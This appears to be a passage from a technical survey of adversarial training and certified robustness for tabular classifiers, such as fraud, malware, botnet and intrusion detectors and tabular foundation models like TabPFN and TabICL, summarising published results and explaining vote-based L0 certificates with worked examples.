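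They explain these outcomes by comparing the changes the attacks make. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. The changes made by PGD and FENCE had a similarity between 0.88 and 0.97, and both attacks changed the same feature most, the bytes sent from port 443. For malware, the changes made by the attacks that need less computation had a similarity of only 0.39 to AIMED's. MoEvA2 mainly changed how often each byte value occurs in a file, whereas AIMED also changed features that describe which functions a program imports.

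The attacks differed even more in the size of their changes. The researchers divided the distance an attack moved a record by the distance to the nearest correctly classified record of the target class. The average was 42.26 for AIMED and about 0.02 for MoEvA2, so AIMED's changes were roughly 2,000 times as large on this scale. The MoEvA2 training may have failed because the changes were too small, involved the wrong features, or both. A test with larger changes could help separate these causes.

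The direction and size of an attack's changes don't fully explain how much training on it helps. The letter-changing attack on film reviews had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the synonym attack and moved reviews about as far, yet training on it helped much less than training on PGD did for botnets. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that its examples were clustered together and missed many of the model's weak spots. The training methods also differed, so the contrast between tasks can't be attributed entirely to the attacks. They attacked the botnet network throughout training, but for malware they added altered records to the data once and retrained a random forest.

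### Changing the transaction instead of the row

A defender can make training attacks more realistic by starting from what the attacker changes directly. Melo, Bravo and colleagues did this at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023). Their model uses about 250 features, many of which summarise a card's or shop's recent history. A fraudster cannot directly set a feature such as "transactions by this card in the last 24 hours". Raising it from 5 to 12 would mean moving other transactions into that period, which would also change other totals.

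Their attack therefore changes the raw fields of one transaction and works out what happens to the derived features. If a card has spent $1,200 in the past hour, including $100 on the current transaction, lowering that transaction to $50 makes the hourly total $1,150. Other changes are harder to carry through:

| Raw change | Effect on derived features | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | recalculate sums and ratios exactly | up to 26 |
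| Time | estimate which totals would change | up to 18 |
| Card number only | restart the card's history, so its count goes back to 1 | 33 |
| Whole card | restart the history and replace the card's other details | 49 |

Changing the location costs 4 and changing the network address costs 3, which brings the total for all the changes to 100. Melo and colleagues based the costs on interviews with fraud experts but describe the values as illustrative.

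When a transaction is moved in time, recalculating its features exactly is slow, because different transactions then fall within the past hour or day. For busy groups, such as all purchases at a large shop, the system looks up the average value at the new time. For small groups, such as one card's purchases, separate models predict the new values. The researchers dropped the features that these models predicted badly, and the detector's accuracy did not fall significantly.

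The detector is a tree ensemble, so PGD does not work on it. The best attack in the study tries a range of values for every raw field, keeps the single change that lowers the fraud score most, and repeats. Training alternates between attacking some of the fraudulent transactions and adding trees that correct the resulting mistakes. Altering 5% of the fraud cases in each round was enough.

The models were trained on data from 34 million online transactions and scored by their average detection rate at false-alarm rates up to 1%. Moderate attacks cut the ordinary model's score by about 30%, and very strong ones made the model no better than guessing. The adversarially trained models largely avoided these losses, but they scored 4% to 7% lower than the ordinary model on unaltered transactions.

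Training with larger attack budgets did not always help. A model trained with a budget of 30, too small to change cards, resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. Including card changes in training makes sense only if fraudsters can get new cards easily.

Melo and colleagues did not train a comparison model on directly edited features, so the benefit of recalculating the features is unknown. It could be small for some detectors, as the botnet results suggest, and decisive for others, as the malware results suggest.

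### Foundation models and their examples

With tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, the defender can also change the *context*, the labelled example rows from which the model predicts. These models learn in advance from huge numbers of artificial tables, and the context for a particular task can contain several thousand rows. A bank could switch the model to a new set of loans by replacing those rows.

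*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested TabPFNv2 and TabICL on three of TabularBench's datasets. The other two have more than 500 features, the most these models can handle. The attacker knew the model and its context, but could change only the record to be classified and had to satisfy the feature constraints. The L2 budget was 0.3 during training and 0.5 for the final attack, so the models had to resist larger changes than they had trained on.

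CAA reduced the two undefended models' robust accuracy on loans to 9.0% and 10.2%, about the same as XGBoost's 10.3%, whereas an undefended STG kept 52.6%.

Djilani and colleagues compared two defences. Adversarial fine-tuning leaves the context alone and adjusts the model's parameters in the usual way. Adversarial in-context learning leaves the parameters alone and looks for changes δ* to the context *C* that make the attacker's best result as poor as possible:

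min_{δ*} E [ max_δ L(h(x + δ | C + δ*), y) ]

Here *h* is the model's prediction for the altered record, given the altered context. In practice, the method is simpler than the formula:

1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Attack the records in one part, using the other four as the model's context.
3. Put the altered records back with their original labels.
4. Do the same for each part, then shuffle and repeat, up to 20 times.

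Each attack starts from the original record, so the changes never add up to more than 0.3. The finished context might contain a risky loan altered to look safe but still labelled risky. When an attacker submits a similar loan, the model can compare it with this example. The procedure never checks whether a particular replacement helps, and Djilani and colleagues call it a heuristic.

The table shows robust accuracy in per cent under CAA. The last three columns name the attack used in training.

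| Data and model | No defence | Fine-tuning, CAA | New context, CAPGD | New context, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 41.2 |
| Loans, TabICL | 10.2 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 39.6 |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 25.2 | 31.2 | 25.9 | 69.4 |
| Phishing, TabICL | 20.2 | 22.6 | 31.0 | 75.6 |
| Intensive care, TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 42.5 | 51.5 |
| Intensive care, TabICL | 30.5 | 32.2 | 50.3 | 54.7 |

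Replacing the context with examples from CAA worked best in every case and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Fine-tuning improved robustness little, and with the weaker CAPGD attack it sometimes reduced it. TabICL's robust accuracy fell from 10.2% to 4.3% on loans and from 30.5% to 14.8% on intensive-care data. Djilani and colleagues think the context matters more because these models rely more on it than on their parameters to learn a new task.

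The defence often fails when the attacker uses a better search than the defender did. With a context built from CAPGD examples, TabPFNv2 still caught 94.7% of phishing sites under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, almost the same as with no defence. Both attacks are subject to the same constraints, so the difference comes from how thoroughly they search. The scores against CAA may also be too high, because the tests of the defended models ran its evolutionary search for only 100 generations. For the undefended models on phishing, extending that search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved robust accuracy.

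Conventional networks with adversarial training remained more robust than the defended TabICL on loans and intensive-care data, where the best reached robust accuracies of about 70% and 67%. On phishing, STG's robust accuracy was 89.8% and the defended TabICL's was 75.6%, but this comparison understates TabICL's performance, because it classified 95.7% of all unaltered addresses correctly and STG only about 86%.

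Some work on foundation models uses "adversarial training" in a different sense. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) generate artificial datasets that are difficult for the model and continue its general training on them. *RAD-TFM* (2026) develops the idea further. Both report gains in ordinary prediction, not in resistance to altered records.

An attacker can also target the context. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) corrupted contexts and transformed features on 49 datasets, and TabPFN's average score stayed above XGBoost's in every condition. Deliberate tampering can be far more harmful. Nassiri and colleagues altered 10 of the 2,000 context records for an intrusion detector, setting a few features to an extreme value and labelling the records benign. Malicious flows with the same values then passed as benign 96% of the time with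 TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% with TabICL. When the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled records went into the context, favouring those closest to the other class had no consistent effect. Djilani and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the context, so their defence also depends on controlling who can edit those records.

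## Ensembles that guarantee robustness to a few changed features

An adversarially trained model can still fail when the attacker searches more thoroughly than the defender did. An L0 certificate proves that the model's decision on a given record stays the same when any small number of features, up to *r*, change by any amount, however thoroughly the attacker searches. Zaro's exact certificates for tree ensembles also give proofs, but only for a known list of free features and changes of limited size.

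Ordinary models often have no protection against changes to a few features. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) attacked a random forest that detects spam using 57 features. Its accuracy was 96% with no attack, 58% when the attacker could change any one feature, and 18% when the attacker could change any two.

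### One vote for each group of columns

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ_0 Adversarial Attacks*, limit the influence of each feature by dividing the table between many models. Their method, feature partition aggregation, works as follows:

1. Divide the columns into groups, with each column in exactly one group.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Let every model vote on a new record, and choose the class with the most votes.

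Changing one column can alter at most one vote, because only one model reads it. Suppose class A wins with *a* votes and the runner-up, class B, has *b*. The attacker does best by turning a vote for A into a vote for B, which narrows the gap by two. After *r* such changes, the gap is *a* − *b* − 2*r*. Class A still wins if this number is positive, or if it is zero and the tie-break rule favours A. The certificate is therefore

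r = ⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋

where *t* is 0 if A wins ties and 1 if B does, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the others are no closer to A than B is, so overtaking A with one of them takes at least as many changes.

Suppose 20 models vote on a transaction, 14 for "fraud" and 6 for "legitimate".

| Votes changed | Fraud | Legitimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 6 | fraud |
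| 3 | 11 | 9 | fraud |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | depends on the tie-break rule |
| 5 | 9 | 11 | legitimate |

The certificate is 4 changed features if ties count as fraud and 3 if they count as legitimate. Hammoudeh and Lowd give ties to the class with the lowest number, so how the defender numbers the classes can affect the certificate.

The proof holds for any kind of model, and it also covers an attacker who alters the same columns in the training data. But it shows only that the decision won't change, so the certificate can also cover a wrong decision by the 14 models.

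Calzavara and colleagues had earlier divided the features between decision trees in a similar way. To resist *b* changed features, they use 2*b* + 1 groups, so that most trees use none of the changed features. The decision can still change, because if three trees vote two to one, a single changed vote reverses the result. They also repeat the random division many times to improve accuracy, so a feature can affect several trees and exact certificates take a lot of computation. With nine groups per division, their spam detector was 88% accurate with no attack, 83% with one changed feature and 77% with two. The defense lowered accuracy by 8 points with no attack and raised it by 59 points with two changed features.

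### Votes over random subsets

An older method, randomized ablation, uses a single model and hides most of the features from it. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, draw many random sets of *k* features, show the model one set at a time, and count its answers as votes. If the attacker changes ρ of the *d* features, only the sets that contain at least one of them can give a different answer. Their share of all possible sets is

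Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

No class can gain or lose more than a share Δ of the votes, so a class with more than 50% + Δ always keeps its majority.

If five of 41 features are changed, a model that uses five features at a time has a Δ of 49.7%, so the winning class needs more than 99.7% of the votes. Using two features at a time lowers Δ to 23.2% and the vote threshold to 73.2%, but each vote is then based on only two features.

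There are usually too many sets of features to try every one, so the method estimates the vote from a sample. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Levine and Feizi mostly used 10,000 sets per prediction and 95% confidence. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, showing the model 45 pixels at a time gave a median certificate of eight pixels and an accuracy of 96.7%.

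### Results on weather and house prices

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the two methods on two tabular datasets, using Jia and co-authors' tighter version of randomized ablation. The Weather data have 128 features, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature. The Ames data have 352 features, and a predicted house price must be within 15% of the true one. The vote-gap argument still applies because both methods predict the median of many estimates, which leaves the permitted range only if enough estimates move past one of its limits.

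| | Weather | Ames |
|---|---|---|
| Single model: accuracy | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| Feature partition aggregation, 21 models: accuracy | 76.1% | 65.5% |
| Feature partition aggregation, 21 models: median certificate | 4 features | 3 features |
| Randomized ablation: accuracy | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| Randomized ablation: median certificate | 1 feature | 1 feature |

The guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy. The 21-model ensemble was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than a single model on Weather and 22.5 points less accurate on Ames. Smaller ensembles lost less accuracy but guaranteed robustness to fewer changed features. With five models, accuracy on Ames was 84.6% and the median certificate covered one changed feature.

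Feature partition aggregation was clearly better than randomized ablation, but the medians, which differ by a factor of three or four, exaggerate the gap. A median of four means that at least half of the test records had a correct prediction certified against four changes. On Weather, the ensemble's share was 50.01%, so it only just reached that median. The best setting of randomized ablation certified 36.2% of records against four changes. On Ames, the shares for three changes were 50.2% for the ensemble and 41.3% for randomized ablation.

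Some of the ensemble's advantage also came from the type of model. The ensemble used boosted trees, while Hammoudeh and Lowd used a linear model for randomized ablation, which needs a model that can handle hidden features. When they used linear models in the ensemble too, its best median certificates fell to three features on Weather and two on Ames. The ensemble was also far faster, because for each record it needs one evaluation per model, while the tighter version of randomized ablation needs up to 100,000 evaluations.

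### What an attacker with five features can still do

In the 2020 intrusion-detection experiment, an attacker who controlled five random features could evade detection about half the time. A certificate of five would rule out evasion by any attacker who controls five features, even one who picks the best five. An ensemble of 21 models provides this certificate only when at least 16 of them agree.

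Few records had that much agreement. With the best number of models, the ensemble gave correct predictions certified against five changes for 43.9% of records on Weather and 38.2% on Ames. Always predicting the median value from the training data would be right for 21.9% and 31.4% of records, respectively, and no attacker could change those predictions. On Ames, the ensemble's guarantee therefore beat a constant guess by only about seven percentage points. The ensemble may do better against real attacks, since the certificate assumes that an attacker who changes a column can always choose the vote of the model that uses it.

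Such certificates need redundant columns, because most of the groups have to support a correct prediction on their own. Calzavara and colleagues point out that every method needs redundancy, because if an attacker can change *b* features at will, an accurate model needs more than *b* good features. A detector that depends on a single strong feature can't meet this requirement, since only one of its groups would contain that feature.

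Dividing the columns among models also loses information about combinations of features. If one model receives the loan amount and another receives the applicant's income, neither can use the size of the loan relative to income. Adding more models makes this worse. On Weather, accuracy fell from 76.1% with 21 models to 28.7% with 101, not far above the constant guess. Hammoudeh and Lowd also let the groups of columns overlap, which slightly improved results against weak attackers but often lowered the share of records certified against stronger ones.

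### Newer L0 certificates

Certifying an existing neural network avoids splitting the features between models, and recent work has made it much faster. The number of possible feature sets makes certification difficult. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so a practical method has to rule out adversarial changes to many sets at once.

For a linear score, the defender can find the worst case by calculating how far each feature could lower the score within its permitted range and adding up the *r* largest amounts. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ_0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses this calculation to bound the values inside a neural network, which made the leading exact method between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests.

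In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) divide the sets of pixels more flexibly and split a group further only when they can't prove it safe. For five changed pixels, their method certified 87.2% of candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier method.

Both papers tested only image networks. A table with 41 features has 749,398 sets of five, so the search should be much easier, but a faster method still can't certify a model as robust if changing a few features fools it.

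*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines a limit on changed categories with a limit on numerical changes, and tests this method on census records with a linear classifier. When no category could change, the method certified correct predictions for over 30% of records at an L2 distance of 1.9, but when two categories could change, it certified none beyond 0.75. The paper presents this test as a check that the method works, not as a comparison with other defences for tabular data.

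### Using knowledge of the frozen columns

L0 certificates assume that the attacker may control any features, which is too pessimistic when the defender knows that the attacker cannot change some of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's definitions allow for this by treating features outside the attacker's control as constants. If the attacker controls only ten of 41 features, the number of possible sets of five features falls from 749,398 to 252.

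The same knowledge could strengthen feature partition aggregation. This is an inference from the vote-gap argument, since Hammoudeh and Lowd's certificate assumes that the defender doesn't know which features the attacker controls. A model that reads only frozen columns receives the same input after any evasion attack, so its vote can't change. With two classes, the attacker can gain only from models that read a free column and currently vote for the winner. If there are *m* of these, the decision is safe whenever

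a − b − 2m > 0

In the table, the vote is again 14–6, the attacker controls five columns, and every model that reads one of those columns is assumed to have voted for "fraud".

| Where the five free columns are | Worst possible vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In five groups | 9–11 | the attacker may succeed |
| In three groups | 11–9 | the decision is safe |
| All in one group | 13–7 | the decision is safe |

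Randomly dividing about 40 columns into 20 groups would nearly always spread the five free columns over four or five groups. A defender who knows which columns are free could put them all in one group, although retraining the models on the new groups might also change the original vote. The free features would then influence only one vote in 20, a drawback similar to that of dropping them.

Li's certificates for network flows cover only changes to features that an attacker directly controls. They limit the L2 size of the change, not the number of features changed, so they don't cover a large enough change to even one of these features. Small changes to many features can also exceed the limit. For example, moving 20 features by 0.15 each gives an L2 distance of 0.67, which a certificate with a smaller radius would not cover.

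### One action that changes many columns

An L0 certificate covers a limited number of changed columns, but a single action by an attacker can change several. In the invented network flow at the start, sending ten extra packets changed five columns. If a different model uses each of those columns, this action can change five votes and turn a 14–6 vote into 9–11. The certificate for three changed columns is still correct, but it doesn't cover this action.

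Categorical features cause the same problem if the defender divides the columns into groups after one-hot encoding. Switching a flow from UDP to TCP changes two columns, which could be in different groups, so a certificate for three changed columns would cover only one such switch plus one other column. The defender can avoid this by keeping all the columns for a categorical feature in the same group.

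The vote-gap argument suggests a similar solution for derived features. If all the columns that one action can change were in the same group, each action would affect only one vote. In the invented flow, however, this would put six of the eight columns in one group, because the duration and the outgoing totals both affect the rates. Only the server's two totals would be left for other models.

Columns calculated from the same packets may each predict well on their own, but they don't give the ensemble independent evidence. The guarantee is more useful when the columns come from separate sources, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's example of a sensor network in which each sensor supplies one feature. An attacker who takes over one sensor can change only one column, and therefore at most one vote.
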